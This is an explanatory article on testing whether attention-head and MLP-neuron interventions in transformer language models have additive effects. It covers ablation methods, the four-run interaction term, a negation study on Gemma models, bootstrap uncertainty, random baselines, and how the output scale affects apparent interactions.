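# Additivity of attention-head and MLP-neuron interventions in language models

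## Heads, neurons and what it means for their effects to add

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predicts the next piece of text using thousands of small units arranged in layers. Most are either attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier in the text, or MLP neurons, which work on one position at a time (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of each layer). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, learn about these units by intervening on them. They remove or replace the output of some units while the model runs and measure how much its answer changes. If a group of heads and a group of neurons act separately, intervening on both at once should change the answer by the sum of their individual effects. The change is often smaller, as Yoon,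 Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* for the units that handle the word "not".

### The residual stream

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the vector at each position is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it.

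Each layer adds to the stream twice. *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out the usual order, with attention first and the MLP after it:

z′ = z + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads)

z″ = z′ + (sum of the outputs of the layer's neurons)

A head compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to one. It takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. Textbooks usually describe a layer's heads as one joint operation, with their results stacked and multiplied by a single matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head alone and adding up the results. A neuron is simpler. It measures how strongly the stream at its own position points along a certain direction, passes that number through a nonlinear activation function,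 and adds the resulting multiple of a fixed output vector to the stream. (Many recent models use a gated neuron, which multiplies two such readings together, but it too writes along one fixed vector.)

Heads and neurons both write to the residual stream by addition, but they read from it nonlinearly. The activation function makes a neuron's response nonlinear, the attention weights depend nonlinearly on the stream, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Since the MLP comes after attention, a neuron reads a stream that already contains the output of the heads in its own layer and in every earlier layer. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, writes the MLP's contribution as g(r), where r is the stream after attention. Because r contains the head's output, the MLP's contribution depends on that output. Neurons also affect later heads. Gould,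 Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" using the first MLP's representation of "Monday".

### Ways of intervening

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines ablation as computing every earlier component as usual, setting the chosen component's output to a new value, and then running the rest of the model with that value. Ablation methods differ in the new value they use.

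Ablation removes a component's normal contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which removes both its average and the part that varies from input to input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model, so some of the measured effect may come from the unusual replacement. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, so it removes only the variation around that average. It tends to have smaller effects, and *Beyond Importance* (2026) calls it gentler than zero ablation. Resample ablation inserts the component's output from another input, which can enlarge the effect because the replacement carries information about the wrong input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeros, means and values from an alternative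 input on the same neurons, and found that values from the alternative input reduced accuracy the most.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured effect of an ablation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 49.7% when they replaced the units' values with means, to 48.0% with zeros, and to between 17.9% and 27.0% with values taken from random text, depending on how they made the text. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a task in which the small model GPT-2 has to name the right person in a sentence, the median component's effect under this constant was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under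 resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess to "spoofing", meaning that the replacement gives later layers misleading information as well as removing information. Because a component's measured effect depends on the replacement value, a test of additivity has to use the same replacement in the single and joint runs.

Restoration needs a pair of prompts, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and the same question without "not". The experimenter runs the model on the negated question but replaces some components' outputs with those from the plain question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend such paired designs because they isolate whatever differs between the prompts and hold the rest constant. However, restoration misses a component that behaves identically on both. Khemais states that,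 in a simplified model with a linear output, copying a component's value across prompts measures exactly the difference between its levels on the two prompts, while zeroing it measures its absolute level on one prompt. Neither effect bounds the other. For example, a head that adds 3 units of support to an answer on both prompts has an ablation effect of −3 and a restoration effect of zero.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

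A change to one component can reach the output by more than one route. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three definitions from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output when the experimenter alters a component and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter alters the component but holds every other component at its original value, so only the component's own addition to the final stream differs. The indirect effect is the change when the experimenter keeps the component's own addition as it was but gives the downstream components the values they would have taken after the alteration.

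Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The neuron's effect on "Prize" is direct, while the head's is entirely indirect because it acts only through the neuron.

Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, because switching the component off removes both its direct contribution to the output and its influence on all later layers (*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, 2026). Removing only the direct contribution takes a different operation. In a two-layer model that sorts lists, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) left the first MLP's output in the residual stream while the second layer read it, then subtracted it just before the model's final step.

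### Why direct contributions sum exactly

That final step explains why direct effects add so well. The model divides the last stream vector by σ (the root mean square of its entries), rescales each entry by a learned factor, and multiplies the result by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. A common output measure is the log-probability gap, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of a rival. When both answers are single tokens, the softmax's normalising term cancels and the gap equals the difference between their logits.

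Write cₖ for the output of component k at the last position, and d for the direction in the stream that separates the two answers, learned factors included. The starting vector counts as one of the components. The stream is a sum, so

gap = (c₁·d + c₂·d + … ) / σ

Each component has its own term, and researchers call reading these terms direct logit attribution, which *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses as a starting point. McGrath and colleagues note that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs as long as σ stays constant. Under that condition, it follows from arithmetic, without any experiment, that deleting the terms of a set of heads or a set of neurons changes the gap by minus the sum of those terms, and that deleting both sets changes it by exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

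Total effects are not guaranteed to add, for two reasons. The first is that σ depends on the whole stream. If removing some heads shrinks σ from 2 to 1.6, every remaining term grows by a quarter, including the neurons' terms. The second is that neurons' outputs change when their input changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contrasts a frozen estimate, which treats head and MLP as independent by computing the MLP's output once and keeping it fixed when a head is removed, with the true computation, which reruns the MLP on the ablated stream.

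Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, rank heads by their direct terms but keep a separate error term for the difference between the summed ranking scores and the measured result of an intervention. The error may be small in a given model, but they stress that this is an additional assumption and does not follow from the residual stream being additive.

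### Four runs and an interaction term

Testing whether total effects add takes four runs of the model on the same prompt, with the same output measure Y. In run 00 the experimenter changes nothing. Run 10 intervenes on the heads, run 01 on the neurons, and run 11 on both. The effects are then:

- single effect of the heads: Y₁₀ − Y₀₀
- single effect of the neurons: Y₀₁ − Y₀₀
- joint effect: Y₁₁ − Y₀₀

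The interaction term is the joint effect minus both single effects, which simplifies to

I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Effects add when I is zero. The shortfall is −I, the sum of the single effects minus the joint effect. When both single effects are positive, a positive shortfall means that the joint effect is sub-additive (smaller than the sum), and a negative one means that it is super-additive (larger). If the interventions lower Y, it is easiest to flip the sign of Y first. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines effects as drops in the output, so its interaction between two components has the opposite sign to I.

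In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "What is not the capital of Spain?" and Y is the log-probability of "Madrid" minus that of "Paris". The intervention restores values from the question without "not". We assume that σ is constant and that all other components together contribute −1 in every run. The heads contribute 0 on the negated prompt and 2 when restored. The neurons contribute −3 on the negated prompt and 0 when restored. But the neurons' inputs depend on the heads' outputs, so if the experimenter restores only the heads and lets the neurons recompute, the neurons' contribution changes from −3 to −1.

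| Run | Heads | Neurons | Sum of contributions | Y | Change from run 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | unchanged | unchanged | −1 + 0 − 3 | −4 | |
| 10 | restored | recomputed | −1 + 2 − 1 | 0 | +4 |
| 01 | unchanged | restored | −1 + 0 + 0 | −1 | +3 |
| 11 | restored | restored | −1 + 2 + 0 | +1 | +5 |

The single effects sum to 7 and the joint effect is 5, so I is −2. The heads' total effect of 4 consists of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 2 through the neurons. In run 11 the experimenter sets the neurons by hand, so the heads cannot affect the output through them. If the neurons had not depended on the heads, run 10 would have given −2, the single effects would have been 2 and 3, and their sum would have equaled the joint effect.

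The size of such a term depends on the prompts as well as on the wiring. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse a closely related quantity, computed from four runs, that measures the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it. For smooth output measures, its size is at most the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the rest of the network curves between the four runs. Two nearly identical prompts can therefore give an interaction close to zero even in a network with a lot of internal dependence. The team also examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, storing each variable in a separate part of the stream. In 99 of them, the interaction was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A network that learned its own arrangement from text should not be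 expected to show this pattern.

Inferring the wiring from the four outputs is harder, because different arrangements can produce the same values. In the example, the shortfall came from neurons reading heads. Suppose instead that the neurons ignore the heads, the restored heads contribute 4 instead of 2, and a later component, outside the intervention, subtracts 2 whenever both sets are restored. The four values of Y are again −4, 0, −1 and +1, so the shortfall alone doesn't show that the neurons read the heads.

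## Testing additivity with four runs: a study of negation

Yoon and colleagues used restoration on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They restored a set of attention heads, then a set of MLP neurons, then both together. In their main model, Gemma 3-12B, restoring the heads moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back to the original answer, and restoring the neurons moved it 24.7%. Restoring both moved it 35.2%, which is less than the 46.1% sum of the separate effects.

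### Paired questions and a normalised measure

The questions come from six existing benchmarks on factual recall, logical reasoning and image understanding. For each question, Yoon and colleagues generated up to four negated versions, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and left the rest of the input unchanged. They had a language model check the negated questions and dropped any that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning. This left 105,048 pairs, which they split into training, validation and test data.

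The analysis of heads and neurons covers only pairs in which the model responded to the negation by replacing its original answer with a suitable alternative, such as "Paris" instead of "Madrid". In the validation data, 1,540 pairs met this condition for Gemma 3-12B and 925 for Gemma 3-4B. Because the two models succeed on different pairs, a difference between their results may come partly from the questions rather than the models.

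The output measure Y is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the alternative. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over all of them. To compare questions with very different gaps, Yoon and colleagues express each change as a share of the distance between the negated and the plain question:

shift = (Y after the intervention − Y₀₀) / (Y on the plain question − Y₀₀)

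A shift of 0% means the intervention changed nothing, and 100% means it restored the full preference for the original answer. In the previous section's invented example, Y₀₀ was −4, and the interventions raised it by 4 (heads), 3 (neurons) and 5 (both). If Y on the plain question were 6, the full distance would be 10, the shifts would be 40%, 30% and 50%, and the shortfall would be 20 percentage points.

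The test therefore needs four runs on the negated question and a fifth on the plain one, which supplies the restored values and the denominator. For any one pair, all three shifts share that denominator, so the average interaction term equals the average joint shift minus the two average single shifts. The size of the shortfall can therefore be calculated from published averages. Those averages are not enough to calculate its uncertainty, which depends on how the effects vary together across questions.

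### Choosing the heads and neurons

Yoon and colleagues used training pairs to choose the components and fixed both sets before measuring effects on the validation pairs. In Gemma 3-12B they searched only the layers after layer 24, where they had found a general signal of negation in another experiment.

They scored each head by how much its attention changes between the plain and the negated question. At the last token of the prompt, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token. The score is the length of the vector of differences between these weights on the two questions. A head that attends to different words can score highly even if the change doesn't affect the answer.

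For neurons they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a restoration from a gradient:

score = (activation on the negated question − activation on the plain question) × (change in g per unit of activation)

Here g is the log-probability of the alternative minus that of the original answer. If negation raises a neuron's activation by 2, and each unit of activation raises g by 0.1, the score is 0.2, so restoring the neuron should lower g by about 0.2. The estimate is linear, but it takes little enough compute to rank all 353,280 neurons in the later layers. Yoon and colleagues averaged the scores within each of the six benchmarks and then across them, and used the top 5 heads and the top 256 neurons in their main analysis.

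Selecting components on separate data matters for measuring additivity as well as single effects. If the interaction varies between prompts, a search for large single effects tends to pick components whose single effects happen to be large relative to their joint effect on those prompts. Part of the shortfall would then disappear on new prompts. If effects added exactly on every prompt, choosing and testing components on the same prompts could not create a shortfall.

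The selection rule still has some effect on the result when separate data are used. The gradient comes from the unmodified negated run, so it measures what a neuron does while the heads are still negated. A neuron that matters only after the heads are restored gets a low score. The rule therefore favours neurons with large effects on their own, and neurons chosen for their effect alongside the restored heads might show a smaller shortfall.

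The selected sets also contain components with different functions. One of the five heads, head 13 in layer 31, attends less to words such as "Spain" under negation and so gives less support to the original answer. Another, head 8 in layer 25, supports answers of the right type, such as cities in general. The best neurons also depend on the relation being asked about, such as "capital of". When Yoon and colleagues ranked neurons separately for each relation, each top 256 shared on average only 21.5% of its members with the overall top 256. The shortfall was measured for two particular sets and averaged over many relations, so it could differ for sets chosen for one relation.

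### Restoring the components

Yoon and colleagues replace values only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the start of its answer, and do not repeat the intervention at later tokens. They replace a neuron's activation before the MLP's output matrix and a head's output before the attention layer's output matrix.

A head has to be ablated before the attention layer's output matrix, because that matrix mixes the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined an existing program that tried to ablate one head by zeroing a slice of the layer's final output, where each slice already contains contributions from every head. In GPT-2, the program's effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. An additivity test with this error would compare arbitrary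 mixtures of heads, even if its arithmetic were right.

As a control, Yoon and colleagues restored five random sets of components, each with the same number of components in each layer as the selected set. The table gives the average shifts in percent, with 95% intervals for the selected sets. The sums, differences and shortfalls are calculated from the published values.

| Model and components | Heads | Neurons | Sum | Both | Shortfall |
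|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B, selected | 21.4 (18.5 to 24.4) | 24.7 (22.4 to 26.8) | 46.1 | 35.2 (32.5 to 38.0) | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3-12B, random | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B, selected minus random | 19.3 | 24.6 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B, selected | 29.5 (26.2 to 32.8) | 22.0 (19.2 to 24.9) | 51.5 | 36.5 (33.3 to 39.8) | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B, random | 12.0 | −0.3 | 11.7 | 12.0 | −0.3 |
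| Gemma 3-4B, selected minus random | 17.5 | 22.3 | 39.8 | 24.5 | 15.3 |

In Gemma 3-12B, restoring the neurons adds 24.7 points on its own but only 13.8 when the heads have already been restored. Restoring the heads adds 21.4 points on its own and 10.5 after the neurons. Both gains shrink by the same amount, 10.9 points, because the two comparisons use the same four runs.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the joint shift is larger than either single shift but smaller than their sum. They do not explain why it is smaller than the sum. This could happen if the neurons receive the heads' outputs as input, but several other arrangements could also produce it.

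For Gemma 3-12B they also report how each answer's log-probability changed, in nats (units of the natural logarithm, where one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7). This makes it possible to see which answer the shortfall comes from:

| Restored | Original answer | Alternative answer | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3.438 | −2.336 | 5.774 |
| Neurons | +4.053 | −2.467 | 6.520 |
| Sum of the two | +7.491 | −4.803 | 12.294 |
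| Both together | +4.937 | −4.548 | 9.485 |
| Shortfall | 2.554 | 0.255 | 2.809 |

About 91% of the shortfall comes from the original answer, which gains much less from the joint restoration than the sum of the single effects. The effects on the alternative answer are nearly additive. The total shortfall is 23% of the summed effects in nats and 24% in normalised shifts, so dividing by each pair's distance did not cause it.

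### Subtracting the random controls

In Gemma 3-4B, restoring random heads alone moves the preference by 12.0%, about two fifths of the effect of the selected heads. Perhaps many heads in these layers behave differently under negation, so copying almost any of them restores some of the original answer. The random sets may also include some of the selected heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how exact layer matching can force this overlap. If most heads in a layer are selected, a control with the same number of heads from that layer must include some of them. The paper therefore adds a control of the same size drawn only from unselected heads.

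Subtracting the controls barely changes the shortfall in percentage points, because the random sets' effects are almost additive. But the shortfall rises as a share of the summed effects, from 24% to 25% in Gemma 3-12B and from 29% to 38% in Gemma 3-4B.

The subtraction also weakens the evidence that the selected heads contribute to the effect beyond what the selected neurons do in the smaller model. Adding the selected heads to the selected neurons raises the shift by 14.5 points (from 22.0% to 36.5%), while adding random heads to random neurons raises it by 12.3 points (from −0.3% to 12.0%). The selected heads therefore have an advantage of only 2.2 points once the neurons have been restored, compared with 8.4 points in Gemma 3-12B.

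This comparison itself assumes additivity, because it assumes that random heads would add as much on top of the selected neurons as they do on top of random neurons. If random heads also lose much of their effect when combined with the selected neurons, the selected heads' advantage is larger than 2.2 points. Checking this requires another joint run, with the selected neurons and random heads.

### Uncertainty of the interaction term

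*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers rarely report uncertainty when they identify the components behind a behaviour. Yoon and colleagues give an interval for each effect, but not for the shortfall. The pairs are not independent, because one question can appear in up to four of them, so Yoon and colleagues bootstrap over questions. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all of each question's pairs, and recompute the average. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

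The same method works for the interaction term if the experimenter first computes the term for each pair and divides it by the distance between that pair's negated and plain questions.

Even without these values, the published intervals give a rough limit on the uncertainty. The standard deviation of a sum or difference is never larger than the sum of the separate standard deviations, however the quantities are correlated. If the errors are roughly normal, the half-width of the interval for the shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the three published half-widths. That sum is 2.95 + 2.2 + 2.75 = 7.9 points for Gemma 3-12B and 3.3 + 2.85 + 3.25 = 9.4 points for Gemma 3-4B. The shortfalls of 10.9 and 15.0 points are both larger, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them.

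Calculating the result for each prompt can give a far smaller uncertainty than this limit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the four-run formula to GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs from a task that requires naming the right person in a sentence. They divided the model's 144 heads into 26 that earlier work had linked to the task and the 118 others, and ablated heads by replacing their outputs with values from a prompt with different names. Ablating the 26 heads lowered the difference between the two names' logits by 4.75 ± 0.14, ablating the others lowered it by 1.44 ± 0.08, and ablating all of them lowered it by 3.68 ± 0.15. Adding the half-widths would give an uncertainty of ±0.37 for the shortfall, the amount by which the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Computing the shortfall for each pair gave 2.52 ± 0.08. The uncertainty was smaller because much of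 the variation between prompts affected several runs alike and cancelled out.

Reporting the individual values is also useful, since an average can hide interactions of opposite sign. Khemais ran the test on three prompts of the same kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B, each time setting one head and one whole MLP block to zero. The interaction was 6.6%, 12.4% and 32.7% of the summed sizes of the single effects. On the prompt with the smallest interaction, both ablations lowered the score, and the joint drop was 0.117 logits less than the sum of the single drops. On the other two, the joint effect was larger than the sum of the single effects. Khemais chose the head and the block separately for each prompt, so these differences reflect the components as well as the wording. Even so, because both signs occurred among only three prompts, a small average interaction would be weak evidence that effects add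 on each prompt.

A bootstrap over questions also misses the uncertainty that comes from the choice of replacement value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement for pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, on a year-completion task. For the second and third MLP layers, the joint drop exceeded the sum of the separate drops by 0.216 ± 0.013 when they replaced outputs with averages, and by 0.194 ± 0.011 when they used values from a paired prompt. The difference had the same sign under both methods for all six pairs they tested, but not the same size.

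### Random pairs of sets as a baseline

A test of additivity should also measure the interaction between components that have no special role. To do this, one can draw a random set of heads and a random set of neurons, intervene on each set alone and on both together, and compute the interaction term. Repeating this many times gives a distribution to compare with the selected pair's interaction term.

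On average, the random control sets of Yoon and colleagues are additive to within 0.3 points in both models, which hints at the result. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a similar contrast among heads alone in GPT-2 small. Ablating a group of eleven related heads changed the score by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding their individual effects, whereas a random set of the same size was roughly additive.

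However, the effects of random components may add only because they are so small. The random neurons in Gemma 3-12B shift the preference by 0.1%, so they have almost no effect to lose when the heads are restored as well. A stricter baseline would match the size of the single effects as well as the number of components. For example, the experimenter could enlarge the random sets until each alone moves the preference by 20% to 25%, and then restore them together. If their joint effect also fell about 11 points short of the sum of their single effects, the shortfall would be a general feature of interventions this strong in Gemma 3-12B rather than specific to the negation components.

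It would also help to restore the selected heads with random neurons, and random heads with the selected neurons, to see whether the interaction depends on having both selected sets. The effects of the random sets would again have to be large enough for a loss to be visible.

Several studies have found that random sets vary too much for a few draws to serve as a baseline. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, altered the attention of selected heads to make audio language models describe a chosen speaker. In Ultravox, five random sets of 29 heads, matched for the number of heads in each layer, had success rates from 0.8% to 65.0%. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads had success rates between 13.3% and 15.8%. In Pythia 1B, a single random draw reported in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) raised a score from 4.05% to 36.05%, but eight further draws averaged 8.02%.

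A bootstrap over questions cannot capture this variation, because every resample uses the same components. Das therefore reports the separate draws instead of a bootstrap interval for the difference between a selected set and a random control. Das notes that the choice of draw hardly matters when an effect is ten times larger than the spread among random sets, but it can reverse the sign of a difference about as large as that spread. The spread of the interaction term has to be measured separately, since it may not resemble the spread of the single effects.

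Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used up to 250 random sets to judge which heads a vision-language model needs in order to use an image. They rank the selected set among the random ones and compute

p = (number of random sets scoring at least as high + 1) / (number of random sets + 1)

The smallest p that a rank test can give is 0.004 with 250 random draws, 0.048 with 20, and 1/6, or about 0.17, with the five that Yoon and colleagues used. Five draws can reveal a large contrast, like the one between 21.4% and 2.1% for heads in Gemma 3-12B, but a rank test needs at least 19 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

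Reusing stored single-head effects provides many controls for single effects with less computation, but it doesn't work for interactions. Huang measured the effect of ablating each of GPT-2's 144 heads alone, then averaged these stored values for 1,000 random groups of five. The selected heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats on new examples, against 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. This required no further model runs, but Huang never ablated the heads in a group together. Each random pair in an additivity test needs its own joint run, because estimating the joint effect by adding the single effects would make the interaction term zero by construction.

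### Several set sizes

Yoon and colleagues also restored the top 1 and top 10 heads, and the top 64 and top 1,024 neurons, but combined only the top 5 heads with the top 256 neurons. Nine joint runs would cover every combination of the three head sets and three neuron sets, and they have already run each set alone. The joint runs would show whether the shortfall occurs even with one head and 64 neurons or only when the combined shift is large.

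The gain from adding components can grow over one range of set sizes and shrink over another, so results at one size are a poor guide to others. In Das's experiments, intervening on the top 25 heads made Ultravox describe the chosen speaker in 28.3% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the top 50 and 98.3% for the top 100. The heads ranked 26 to 50 added 40.9 points, more than the first 25 achieved alone, while the next 50 added 29.1 points. Das did not test the added heads by themselves, so these figures do not measure an interaction.

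### Removing the negation signal

In a follow-up, Yoon and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. They averaged the difference between the residual stream on negated and plain questions at the last prompt token, and called this average the negation signal. Subtracting it at layer 24 of Gemma 3-12B, on 612 factual pairs, moved the preference 32.3% of the way back to the original answer. When they subtracted it again while holding the selected heads and neurons at the values they normally have under negation, the shift fell to 9.2%.

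So 23.1 of the 32.3 points, or about 72%, disappeared when the two sets could not respond to the loss of the signal. The shift also fell in the other three models, from 29.4% to 11.6% in Gemma 3-4B, from 21.0% to 9.3% in Llama 3.1-8B, and from 5.0% to 1.0% in Qwen3.5-9B, where there was little effect to begin with. In every model, holding the selected components also prevented more returns to the original answer than holding random ones did.

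This is good evidence that the two sets together carry much of the signal's effect, but it does not test additivity, because Yoon and colleagues only held both sets at once. The loss of 23.1 points is compatible with any kind of interaction. If holding the heads alone removed 10 points and holding the neurons alone removed 13.1, the effects would add. If the separate losses were 18 and 15 points, the effects would be sub-additive, and if they were 5 and 5, the effects would be super-additive.

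The single effects from the restoration experiment cannot replace the runs missing from the follow-up, because the setups differed. The restoration experiment started from an intact negated run, used all six benchmarks and changed only the last prompt token. The follow-up started from a run without the negation signal, used two benchmarks and continued the intervention while the model generated its answer. A four-run test of the follow-up would subtract the signal in every run, and would hold neither set in the first, only the heads in the second, only the neurons in the third and both in the fourth. Yoon and colleagues report the first and last of these, so two more runs for each pair would complete the test.

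## How the measuring scale can create or hide a shortfall

A shortfall is the amount by which a measured joint effect falls below its predicted value. The prediction assumes that two independent effects add on the chosen scale, which may not be true on every scale. Yoon and colleagues found a shortfall in Gemma 3-12B that is 24% of the summed effects when measured by the log-probability gap. The shortfall is 28%, 11% or 38% when measured by how often the model returns to its original answer, depending on how independent effects are assumed to combine.

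### The same effects on several scales

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "Madrid" and "Paris", each a single token. On the negated question, the gap Y in favour of "Madrid" is −3. Restoring the heads adds 2 to Y, restoring the neurons adds 3, and neither effect depends on the other, so restoring both adds 5. Because there are only two answers, every other measure can be calculated from Y. The probability of "Madrid" is 1/(1 + e^−Y), and its odds (its probability divided by that of "Paris") are e^Y. The last row of the table shows the odds divided by their value without intervention, minus 1, so that no change counts as zero.

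| Measure | Neither | Heads | Neurons | Both | Sum of single changes | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Log-probability of "Madrid" | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.13 | 4.09 | 2.92 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.69 | −2.13 | −0.91 | −2.08 |
| Probability of "Madrid" | 4.7% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 67.4 points | 83.3 points |
| Relative change in odds | 0 | 6.4 | 19.1 | 147.4 | 25.5 | 147.4 |

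The network is the same in every row, but the effects are additive in the gap, sub-additive in the log-probability of "Madrid", and super-additive in its probability and odds.

The direction of the error depends on how the measure curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero when the output measure is affine (a linear function plus a constant) over the region between the four runs, or when it splits into one term for each intervention. If two effects h and n add exactly in the gap, their interaction in some other measure f(Y) is

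I = h × n × (average of f″ between the four runs)

where f″ is the second derivative, or curvature. Two positive effects therefore look super-additive where the measure bends upwards and sub-additive where it bends downwards. Probability does both, since its curve bends upwards below 50% and downwards above. If the heads added 4 to the gap and the neurons 5, the single gains in probability would sum to 152 points, which is impossible, and the joint gain would be 95.

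Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, because each component adds a vector to the residual stream and so can easily change the difference, but not a probability, by a fixed amount. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes the logit difference as the generally recommended measure, because it is linear in the residual stream and is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally.

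The choice of scale can change an experiment's conclusions. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, while the model recalled facts. They used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject. When they took the replacement values from a prompt with a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

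The gap can also be misleading because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, general damage to the model brings all answers closer together, which raises a negative gap. Such damage also produces a shortfall. For example, if two interventions each halve a gap of −4, each alone raises it by 2, but together they raise it by only 3, to −1, instead of 4. General damage probably does not explain the negation result, because it would not make the model give the original answer in more than half of the cases, as the joint restoration did in Gemma 3-12B.

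Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a common alternative for a single answer. They compare the answer with all its rivals combined and have no upper or lower limit, but they can be noisy when p is near 0 or 1. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests them as the output score for interactions between input variables. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how well interaction scores recover known rules from a model's decisions on clinical notes, using the same 32 combinations of five words for log-odds and probabilities. When either of two trigger words was enough, log-odds recovered 97.5% of the rules and probabilities 87.7%. When the decision needed both words, probabilities recovered all of the rules and log-odds 91.1%. The paper attributes the lower log-odds result to noise from clipping, which keeps probabilities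 away from zero before the logarithm is taken.

### Ratios, distances and percentages

A ratio measure tends to make independent effects look super-additive. If restoring the heads multiplies the odds by 1 + r and restoring the neurons multiplies them by 1 + s, independent effects on the log-odds multiply the odds by both factors:

(1 + r)(1 + s) − 1 = r + s + rs

The extra term rs is the whole apparent interaction. In the example above, it is 6.4 × 19.1, or about 122. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind to measure gender bias, and subtracts the single values from the joint value to show how components interact. On that scale, two independent components that each raise the measure would give a positive result. A negative result is stronger evidence of an interaction, because the scale pushes the joint effect above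 the sum. For a single prompt, taking the logarithm of 1 plus the measure before subtracting removes the extra term. For an average over prompts, the logarithm must be taken for each prompt before averaging, because a few very large ratios can otherwise dominate the average.

Measures of distance raise a similar problem. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It sets attention heads to zero and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's whole next-token distribution moves. Zeroing ten heads together produced a KL divergence 0.963 times the sum of their separate divergences for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper interprets the larger values as a sign of dependencies between heads.

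However, for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that make the same small change together give four times the divergence of one head, or twice the sum of their separate divergences, even if their effects on the logits add exactly. For ten heads with equally large effects, the ratio of joint to summed divergence is 1 + 9ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their changes to the logits. A correlation of 0.03 to 0.05 would be enough to give the ratios of 1.27 to 1.48. Zeroing whole heads may cause changes too large for this approximation, but the ratios alone are weak evidence that the heads depend on one another.

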